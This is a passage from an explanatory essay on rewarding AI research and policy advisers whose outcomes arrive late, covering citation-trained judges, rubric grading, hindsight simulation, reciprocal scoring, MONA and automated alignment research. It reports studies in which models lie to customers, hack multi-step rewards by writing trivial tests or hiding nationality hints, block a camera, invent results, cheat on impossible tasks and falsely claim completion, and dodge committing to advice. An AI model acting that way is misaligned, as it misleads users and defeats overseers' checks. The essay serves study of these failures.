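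Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the generator's ideas, so the ideas have no citations. Three other language models compared them with ideas the same generator produced before training, and voted on which would be cited more. The trained generator won 81.5 per cent of the comparisons. The three graders had picked the more cited of two published papers with 84.4 per cent accuracy, but nobody has tested them on ideas that exist only as abstracts.

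Citations seem to have contributed only part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator against a judge that had not been trained on citations, and that generator won 73.0 per cent of its comparisons. Most of the rise above 50 per cent therefore came from training the generator to score well with a language model, whether or not that model had been trained on citations. The graders were also language models and may favour the same things as the judge. Training on a judge's approval also tends to select ideas that the judge overrates.

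Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove some of these problems. They extracted the research goal and idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and placed it in one of five classes, from fewer than about 0.3 citations a year to 40 or more. Their reward model predicts a paper's class from its goal and idea. It predicted the right class 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5, and was within one class 90.6 per cent of the time.

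Dividing citations by a paper's age doesn't remove the bias against slow starters. After three years, the routine paper in the invented example averages 10 citations a year, which is "medium" on this scale, and the novel one averages 2, which is "low". After fifteen years, the routine paper's average has dropped to 3.6 and the novel one's has risen to 14, so they have swapped classes. A reward model trained on recent papers would learn the three-year ranking.

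Kale and colleagues then used the predicted class as the reward for a generator. Three language models judged whether each idea it produced was impactful compared with the one in the real paper. The table shows how often they judged that it was.

| Grader | Before training | After imitating real ideas | After training on predicted citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
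| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

All three graders preferred the generator trained on predicted citations. But one approved of four ideas in five and another of only one in five, so a laboratory can't use these figures to estimate what share of the ideas is worth trying. The generator also invented results, a habit it either learned in training or already had, even though the reward model's training data excluded results. An idea that Kale and colleagues present as an improvement, for software that detects faked faces, claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", but nobody had built the software or run it on any dataset.

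*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by rewriting each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and by deducting points if the idea presents hoped-for results as established. It also replaces citations with the taste of individual researchers. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings.

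The reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas the other researcher preferred about 75 per cent of the time. Those trained on the language models' ratings reached only 46 to 67 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the rating method, since the humans gave one overall rating and the language models added up several. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that approval from three language models shows what scientists would think. It doesn't show that the scientists are better judges, because nobody carried out these ideas either.

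Another weakness appears only when someone looks at many ideas together. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine language models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas connected separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the ideas in the published papers. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked the models to find gaps across several papers. But if the pattern is general, a funder could approve a hundred sensible proposals and find that half of them take the same kind of approach, which a reward based on each idea's own merits would not prevent.

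### Grading the plan item by item

A research plan gives a grader more to check than a title and abstract do. With rubric rewards, a grader checks the plan against a list of requirements, and training rewards plans that meet more of them. For a trial of a new reading curriculum, the requirements might include assigning schools at random, measuring reading before the trial starts, and specifying how to handle pupils who move away. A plan that meets two of the three would receive two-thirds of the reward.

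*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies this approach to plans written by language models. Under the paper's instructions, the model must explain how it will carry out each step and why the step is needed, and account for anything that might confound the results. It must not praise its own plan or claim to have already done experiments.

With a rubric, graders could have caught some of the flaws that Si and colleagues' reviewers noticed only after the work was done, such as the lack of a serious rival method for comparison. Graders can check for that when the plan arrives, and they are more likely to agree about it than about whether an idea is exciting. Grading with a rubric is close to Rittel's idea of judging a plan by the reasoning behind it, except that someone writes the objections down in advance.

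But a plan can meet every requirement and still discover nothing. The rubric for the reading trial would give full marks to a careful test of a useless curriculum. A rubric can also penalise originality. If its requirements come from a paper that already answered the question, a plan that takes a different and better route may miss several of them. And a model trained on rubrics for long enough may learn to mention every likely requirement, whether or not it matters to the question.

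### Questions with unpublished answers

Graders would know more if they had already done the research themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a method based on this, called shadow evaluation. Evaluators find a good unpublished paper, give its central question to an AI system, and ask the paper's authors to grade the system's work. Because the paper is unpublished, the system can't have read the answer. The authors have spent months on the question and know many of the approaches that fail.

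The evaluators tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2026. They gave AI agents, which can write and run programs on their own, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either paper's research question.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail. The papers' authors graded rivals to their own work, and may have undervalued an approach they hadn't thought of. Having a second group of experts grade both the agents' work and the authors' work blind would help correct for that. People still choose the question, so the method tests how well an agent can pursue a promising question, but not whether it can find one. The authors also don't know whether anyone will care about their discoveries in ten years.

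Shadow evaluation is better suited to testing a system than to training it, because each question takes days of computing and an expert's time. Outsiders could repeat more of this work if developers released better records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a system's best result was typical or a lucky one among many attempts.

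Ding and colleagues note that a program called a proof assistant can verify every step of a mathematical proof, so developers can train a system on thousands of proofs and know which are correct. But this check doesn't show which theorems were worth proving.

### Carrying out the trained ideas

Testing whether citation training produces better research requires doing the research. Someone could use a citation-trained model and the same model without that training to generate one follow-up idea each for twenty papers, making twenty pairs. Forty researchers would then each carry out one idea, assigned at random and without a label showing its source, as in Si and colleagues' study. Reviewers who also didn't know the source would decide which project in each pair had turned out better.

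A developer who expects a large benefit can test for it fairly cheaply. If the trained generator really won 81.5 per cent of the time, as the language models judged, a trial with twenty pairs would have about an 85 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the forty researchers would cost roughly $106,000, plus computing and reviews. If the true win rate were only 60 per cent, the trial would need about 200 pairs and ten times the money.

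The reviewers' verdicts would still be early, so somebody should follow both sets of projects for years. All forty researchers would have to publish their results, including the failures, or the comparison would cover only the successes. The evaluators could count citations after two, five and fifteen years and check whether others had used the methods. A few papers usually receive most of the citations, so one lucky project could decide a comparison of twenty pairs. The follow-up would therefore need many more pairs. It would also show whether the judge's scores still predict success among ideas written to score well, which the surrogate index has to assume.

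The generator would be long obsolete by the time the fifteen-year results arrived, but developers could still use them to learn whether early citations are a safe reward for later systems. A partial answer will come sooner and take very little work, because Tong and colleagues already have their judge's choices for the 904 pairs of papers from 2025. Anyone with those records can count the citations again in 2030 to see how many pairs have a different leader, and whether the judge had picked the early leader or the paper that overtook it.

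## Whether an AI adviser can be trained on consequences not yet seen

A judge trained on citations at least learns from papers that people have had time to cite. Developers who want an AI system to advise a council on a freeway have to reward its advice before anyone has driven on the road. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome:

| Method | What would earn the adviser a reward |
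|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | A rater likes the advice after reading a simulated account of what followed |
| Training on resolved forecasts | The adviser correctly predicts other events, whose results people already know |
| Reciprocal scoring | The adviser's prediction is close to the median prediction of an independent group |
| Approval of steps | An overseer thinks each step is useful, before seeing any results |

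### Ratings before and after the purchase

Chatbot developers rely heavily on foresight feedback, ratings that people give before they see the consequences of an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these ratings reward a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three sets on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and buying a set without the required feature as −1. When suitable sets are on sale, buying one scores the lowest price among them divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable set scores 1.

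| Chatbot's answer | What the customer does | Value she expects | Value she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest set has 8K (false) | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

The lie gets a higher rating than the truth if she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, but a lower one if she rates it after unpacking the television. The later rating is called hindsight feedback. Developers can't collect it by having thousands of people buy the wrong television, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate what happens after the purchase and show the result to the rater.

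They define the two values like this, where U is the customer's utility, meaning the discounted sum of everything that follows from her decision, and s is the true state of the world, including what the television can do:

Foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

The chatbot can change the customer's beliefs by talking to her, but it can't influence the simulator's output if developers leave out the conversation and give the simulator only a record of what she bought. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate either. If it wrongly treats a set as having 8K one time in five, lying earns an average reward of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which is still less than the 0 for honesty. If it made that mistake more than half the time, lying would score higher than honesty.

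Liang and colleagues tested the method on an invented shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. The chatbot had the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The larger model made this choice right after the conversations for one version of the chatbot, and for the other only after it was shown whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The table gives the shop results for one of the two chatbots they trained, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains a reward model first, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the choices.

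| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers delighted, though they would have been better off buying nothing. For the restaurant and course advisers too, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, true utility under PPO was 0.12, slightly worse but still positive.

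They then recruited 200 people to use the shop, half with each version of a second chatbot:

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on ratings, because people gave the two chatbots almost the same score until they found out what they had bought.

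### From televisions to housing policy

In the shop, a list of features shows whether the customer got what she needed. For a housing policy, the simulator would have to forecast rents, building and migration over decades, and would present that forecast as though it were history. A rater who reads that a new district is thriving in 2050 may trust this more than a planner's prediction that it will thrive, although the evidence is no better. Before using such a simulator, developers should test how well it reproduces the long-term outcomes of old policies.

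Keeping the adviser from influencing the simulator would also be harder. In the shop, the simulator needs only a record of which television the customer bought. To simulate a housing plan, it has to read the plan, and if the adviser writes that the towers "will revive the district", the simulator may predict that they will. Developers could have someone reduce each plan to a list of actions, such as how many flats the city will build, where and by when. This would remove much of the sales talk, but an adviser could still learn which actions the simulator overrates.

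Liang and colleagues report a failure that would matter even more for policy. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and it met her requirement, so a rater who learned only that would have no reason to mark the chatbot down. The simulation didn't show what would have happened if she had bought the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater full information about all the options, which did better. Doing the same for a freeway would mean also simulating the bus alternative and trusting the difference between the two simulations.

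The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N periods, the estimated difference in value between two pieces of advice can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one period. They present this as support for their method, because the limit shrinks quickly as N grows. But with a discount rate of about 4 per cent a year, it shrinks too slowly to help much with a freeway. If γ is 0.96 and each year's result lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two plans is 25. A simulation of 10 years could be wrong by up to 16, one of 50 years by 3.1, and one of 100 years by 0.4. These limits cover only the years left out, and assume that the simulated years are right.

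### Events that have already happened

Developers can avoid simulation by training a model on real events whose results are already known. They have it estimate the probability that something will happen by a certain date, then compare the estimate with what happened. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The expected penalty is lowest when the estimate matches the event's real chance. If that chance is 70 per cent, an estimate of 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for an estimate of 100 per cent and 0.25 for 50 per cent.

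One event can also be used to score any number of forecasts. Suppose a model gives four estimates of the probability that a port's freight will grow next year: 20, 60, 60 and 90 per cent. If freight grows, the penalties are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.01, which provide the four scores required for the training step. The forecasts can share an outcome, unlike rival plans for one site, because none of them affects the freight.

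Training needs many thousands of questions, which used to be slow to write. Language models can now draft them from news articles, check them for ambiguity and remove duplicates. The harder problem is keeping the answers from the model being trained, because a model whose training text includes an event's outcome can reproduce it instead of forecasting it. Developers therefore need questions about events that happened after the model's training text ends. If the model can search the web, they also have to block everything published after the date of the question. Even then, a page with an old date may contain later edits, and a question about whether a particular minister will resign hints at the answer if it was drafted from an article about that minister's surprise resignation.

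These safeguards limit how far ahead the model can be trained to forecast. The text it learned from has to end before the question opens, and the answer has to be known before developers train the model on that question. If the text ends in January 2025 and the forecasting training happens in October 2026, no question can span more than 21 months. To train on ten-year forecasts, developers would need a model built only from text that is at least ten years old. They could build one, but it would have less text to learn from, and it would learn to forecast a decade that may not resemble the next.

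A good forecaster can be a bad adviser. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why with the example of face masks. To use invented figures, suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mask mandate would save lives in both cases.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 400,000 | 90,000 |
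| Chance that the government imposes one | 90% | 10% |

If there is a mask mandate, the pandemic is probably severe, so the correct forecast is 0.9 × 400,000 + 0.1 × 90,000 = 369,000 deaths. If there is no mandate, the pandemic is probably mild, so the correct forecast is 0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 = 140,000. A model trained on resolved questions would learn to give both figures. A minister who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the mandate causes deaths, although it reduces them in both severe and mild pandemics.

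Karger and colleagues would instead ask how many people will die if the government imposes the mandate immediately and everything else stays the same. The minister needs to know this. But the government will either impose the mandate or not, so no one can observe how many people die both with it and without it.

### When no event will settle the question

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward good forecasts before the outcome is known. Researchers recruit forecasters who have done well on questions that were settled, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and pay each person more the closer she comes to predicting the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

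The method depends on that expectation. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, say 100 million after a quick search, or build a serious model and say 500 million. Once they agree on any of these numbers, none of them gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always builds a serious model, they can win only by building one too.

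To test whether people make this effort, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast outcomes such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real figures, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of an expert panel, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. So being scored against a panel improved forecasts about as much as being scored against reality. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, scoring against reality did somewhat better (−0.61 versus −0.51).

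This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions were about events less than four weeks away, and the experts on the panel were good at such questions, with a median score of −0.87. Nobody could pick a panel of experts that good at questions about 2080.

Karger and colleagues also used the method on a real policy question. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' predictions converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations stand up well in hindsight. The convergence alone would not show that the recommendations were good, because the scoring rewards agreement.

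The greatest weakness of this scoring is that it misses an error both groups share and penalises anyone who corrects it. Suppose that two groups of three forecast how much extra traffic the invented freeway will attract. One group says 10, 12 and 14 per cent, and the other says 11, 12 and 15. Both medians are 12, and no forecaster is more than 3 points from the other group's median. But all six used a standard traffic model that leaves out the houses people will build along the road, and the true figure is 40. A forecaster who realises this and says 40 receives a penalty of 28² = 784, whereas she would receive 0 for saying 12.

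Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a forecaster ignores something she knows because she doubts that the other group knows it. They suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. That works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not if all 50 learned the same traffic model at university, because their chances of noticing what the model leaves out are not independent. Karger and colleagues' mathematical argument has the same gap, since it assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average.

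Developers who used the method to train an AI adviser would have to choose its peers carefully. Two copies of one model were trained on the same text and would make many of the same mistakes, so they could earn high rewards by agreeing with each other. A panel of people, or of models from different companies, would be better. The panel should also make its forecasts without seeing the adviser's reasoning, so the adviser can't earn a reward by persuading it.

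Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, recommend it for questions about human survival in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but they say the gains may be modest and limited to plans for the next one to five years.

### Approving each step

All three methods try to find out, or guess, what the advice will lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, think it is sometimes safer to keep results out of the reward. Their concern is a system that earns a high score through several steps that look harmless separately, which they call multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each step with the rewards that come later. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

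Ordinary training: value of step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: value of step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to make long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small experiments. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. The model given ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, then wrote poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

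In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and so scored higher than it could have without that information. Given a Welsh teacher and an English teacher with identical finances, it described the same figures favourably for one and doubtfully for the other. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its decisions got much worse. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap made no difference.

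The third experiment was a simple grid in which a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. When it planned far ahead, the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could earn the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

These results are directly relevant to hindsight simulation. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment but based the approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary received whatever reward that decision earned. The hidden hints came back because the frozen copy also responded to the tone. The researchers conclude that feedback based on consequences is risky even if someone else produces the consequences, and that developers should use foresight feedback and find other ways to stop flattery.

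The two papers seem to give opposite advice because they describe different ways to cheat. Liang and colleagues showed that foresight feedback can teach a chatbot to lie to the person who rates it. In the shop, the chatbot couldn't change the television, so judging by results was safe. In the software experiment, the model wrote the tests used to judge its own work, so it could change the result on which it was rated.

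A policy adviser could cheat in both ways. Suppose a city asks it to choose a measure of success for a housing programme and then to design the programme. If the final score rewards both steps, the adviser may learn to choose building permits, which are easy to issue, and then design a programme that issues many of them. MONA removes that incentive because the overseer judges the choice of measure separately, by asking whether permits show that people are better housed. But the adviser could still make a bad measure sound good, since MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, including flattery, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

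A system trained with MONA will also miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would almost never find such a move. That loss would be pointless in Go, where the final score is always right, but it is easier to accept for a freeway, because nobody can tell a brilliant surprise from a blunder for decades. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways.

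The experiments were also far simpler than a policy task. Those with language models had only two steps, used a small model, and gave it an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality when they meant to penalise it, and the results hardly changed. They think this is because the model avoided the subject even before training. So the experiment shows that hidden hints can develop, but provides little evidence about whether monitoring causes them.

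MONA's main attraction for long tasks is that nobody has to wait for the late outcome. Its success then depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance, which again means judging plans by the reasons for them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a prediction market or a whole research project instead of one person's opinion, as long as the approval doesn't use the results of the system's own actions. A model trained on resolved forecasts or a panel that uses reciprocal scoring could also help the overseer.

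### Advice that never commits

All these methods assume that the adviser recommends something. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* that language models often don't. They gave 25 models 405 exercises based on American and Chinese planning examinations and university courses. They found that when an exercise set two legitimate values against each other, models tended to list every consideration and then avoid choosing. They call this "wickedness paralysis", after Rittel and Webber. Their example is a request for a zoning exception that would help provide affordable housing but change a neighbourhood's character. Typical answers went through housing supply, fairness, property rights and precedent, then concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests.

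Deng and colleagues observed this but didn't count how often it happened. Nearly all the models were small ones that anyone can download, and the three commercial ones were cheap versions, so stronger models may behave differently.

The benchmark's scores don't measure this kind of judgement either. The models averaged 89.6 per cent on the level called "remember" and 37.9 per cent on "evaluate". The "evaluate" exercises were tame problems, because the examiners had the answers, and a model had to give the correct technical term, such as the name of a theory about cities with several centres. A model could fail to recall the name and still give good advice on a zoning dispute, so the low score doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

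It isn't obvious that the adviser should choose. Rittel thought that no expert had special authority over questions of value, and a council may not want a chatbot to decide how much a neighbourhood's character is worth. But the adviser could say that the exception would probably add 40 homes and set a precedent for two nearby streets, and that the council should grant it if it cares more about the homes. The council would still make the value judgement, and the adviser's prediction could turn out to be wrong, unlike advice to balance all interests or the impact statements that predicted some effect on fish.

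Deng and colleagues blame training that rewards balanced and uncontroversial answers. If they are right, the choice of reward should make a difference. A rater who sees only the answer will find little to object to in a balanced list. Under the Brier score, a model that always answers 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, so it can do better by giving a higher or lower probability whenever it has relevant information. With hindsight simulation, the result depends on how developers score inaction. In the shop, buying nothing scored 0, which is fair when the decision is whether to buy a television. But a council's refusal to grant the exception also has consequences, including homes that don't get built, and the simulation would have to count them.

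### A test on old decisions

Researchers could compare these rewards on policies whose late outcomes are already known. They would train a copy of the same model with each reward and keep an untrained copy for comparison. Each copy would then read only what officials knew when they made a past decision, and recommend an option. Randomised trials are the best source of such decisions because they show how both options turned out. For a job programme from the 1980s, each copy would recommend for or against the programme, and the researchers would check whether the group offered the programme or the control group was earning more nine years later.

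The main difficulty is that the models were probably trained on accounts of the famous trials. Removing names and places would not hide an experiment as well known as Perry Preschool. The researchers could use a model trained only on text from before the results appeared, or choose obscure trials and check whether the model can fill in details they left out. Better still, they could use trials whose late results nobody has looked up yet. Training data can't include what the youngest children in the housing voucher lottery earn as adults, for example, if nobody has calculated it.

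The test would need many trials. If one copy chose the better option in 60 trials out of 100 and another in 75, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to take seriously. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, because many programmes have little effect. Chance then decides which group comes out ahead, which pulls every copy's score towards 50. Researchers should therefore prefer large trials with clear late results. They should also record what the simulator predicted for each trial, to check directly whether simulated consequences resemble real ones.

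A test on past decisions would be unfair to MONA, though. No adviser can change what happened in a trial that ended in 1995, so the test would show the drawback of ignoring results but not the protection it provides. Many old trials recorded several early measurements, such as whether people had a job after 18 months and whether it was permanent. To measure the protection, researchers could have each copy first choose which of these should decide its score, then choose the programme. They could train some copies on the final score and others on an overseer's approval of each step. If the copies trained on the final score learned to pick measurements that made their programmes look good, and the people in those programmes later earned less, that would be a reason to accept MONA's drawback.

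## Whether AI can be trusted with work that must be right the first time

Old decisions can serve as a test because their outcomes are known. AI developers will have no past outcomes to check against if they use AI systems to show that a more capable successor is safe to release. A mistake in that research may stay hidden until the successor is in wide use, when the harm may be impossible to undo. Building an urban freeway is also irreversible, and its effects also appear late, but it damages only one city. Some researchers fear that an AI system with the wrong goals could do catastrophic harm, though others dispute the size of that risk.

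In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan for automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under this plan, developers first confirm that an AI research agent isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of the agent then help people study its successor. They use the results in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the developers release the successor and use it to help assess the next system.

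The plan fails if the first agent sabotages the research, or if nobody finds a way to make the successor safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside, and point out that in the second case the developers would at least know they had failed. They focus on agents that aren't scheming but still produce research that is persuasive and wrong.

### Why nobody can check the assessment

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, because experts can verify the answer. Others are fuzzy, but people still judge them well. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a third kind, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment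 on a weak model implies about a much stronger one.

A safety assessment depends on judgement because developers can't measure alignment directly. They can't give a powerful system a real opportunity to do serious harm and see what it does. Instead they use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results show about the system the developers want to release.

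Scientists have often made such judgements badly. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they were free to keep testing and the belief did no great harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe feedback loop, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

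How important it is to get an assessment right the first time depends partly on what the developers do with it. If they release the system to a few closely monitored users, they may find some mistakes while the harm is still tolerable. But a limited release would not reveal a fault that appears only when the system has the power to do great damage. Testing can also do harm, since some AI evaluations in 2026 affected real systems outside the test.

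### Errors that survive review

If developers train research agents on human approval, the errors that remain will be those that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, of which 60 are sound, 30 contain errors that reviewers catch, and 10 contain errors that they miss. If training eliminates every kind of report that reviewers reject, the share with errors falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent (10 out of 70). But reviewers catch none of the remaining errors, and an approved report is as likely to be wrong as it was before training. If persuasive reports are easier for the agent to write than sound ones, further training could make approved reports less reliable.

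Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to find than a person's. An agent may make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. If they start to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that relies on it.

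These are good reasons for concern, but they don't show how often such errors occur. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of coding tasks designed to be impossible, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates don't apply to ordinary research. People also detected the cheating. Experts could compare agents with people by spending weeks looking for errors in reports by both, then counting how many of each kind the usual reviewers had missed.

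### Ten tests with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if the uncertainty stated in each of its reports is correct. Suppose developers think a new system has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. They run ten tests. A good system passes all of them, but each test misses a bad system 30 per cent of the time. The new system passes all ten.

| How the tests are related | Chance that all ten miss a bad system | Chance that the system is bad after ten passes |
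|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | About 6 in a million | Less than 1 in a million |
| There is a 5% chance of a flaw that makes all ten miss | 5% | 0.6% |
| They always fail together | 30% | 3.2% |

The first figure is 0.3¹⁰. In the middle row, when there is no shared flaw, the tests fail independently at a rate slightly below 30 per cent, which keeps each test's overall miss rate at 30 per cent. In the last row, the other nine tests only repeat the first, so the developers learn no more than they would from a single test.

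The middle row is the most troubling because the connection between its tests is hard to notice. Any two of them both miss a bad system 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for independent tests. An evaluator who compared them in pairs on a few dozen bad systems would probably see nothing unusual. Yet all ten miss a bad system 5 per cent of the time, more than 8,000 times as often as ten independent tests would. Adding ninety more tests of the same kind would leave that figure at 5 per cent, while adding one test that fails for unrelated reasons would reduce it to 1.5 per cent, even if that test also missed 30 per cent of bad systems.

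Bowkis and colleagues identify several sources of shared error. Copies of an agent have the same training, human reviewers have similar blind spots, and separate papers may rest on the same theory of how AI models behave. A new ability can also undermine many results at once. If the successor learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't may fail. Safety engineers sometimes map which conclusions depend on which assumptions, which helps with the connections somebody has noticed. Developers could also rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, but if an agent chooses the papers, they have to trust its choice.

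### One critical try

The idea that alignment allows no second try is older than automated research. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

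Engineers may get only one chance to land a probe on a distant moon, but they can freeze, shake and overheat its parts on Earth first. These tests are useful because metal behaves the same way on both worlds. But an AI system much more capable than its predecessors may behave differently from them, and it may recognise when people are testing it. So Christiano's reply depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which is one of the judgements Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

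John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes several ways trial and error can fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A software manager who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages will get programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks training an AI system on human approval similarly teaches it to hide its problems. Trial and error can also fail because people don't ask the right question. Someone might build a cheap fusion generator designed by an AI system and find that it works perfectly, but never ask whether others could turn it into a bomb.

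His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The harm to people's brains appeared only after decades of widespread use, so no laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed it. This is a good example of slow feedback, but a weaker one of having no second try, because countries later banned the fuel even though they couldn't undo the harm. Doctors also knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, so people had grounds to object without waiting for the results.

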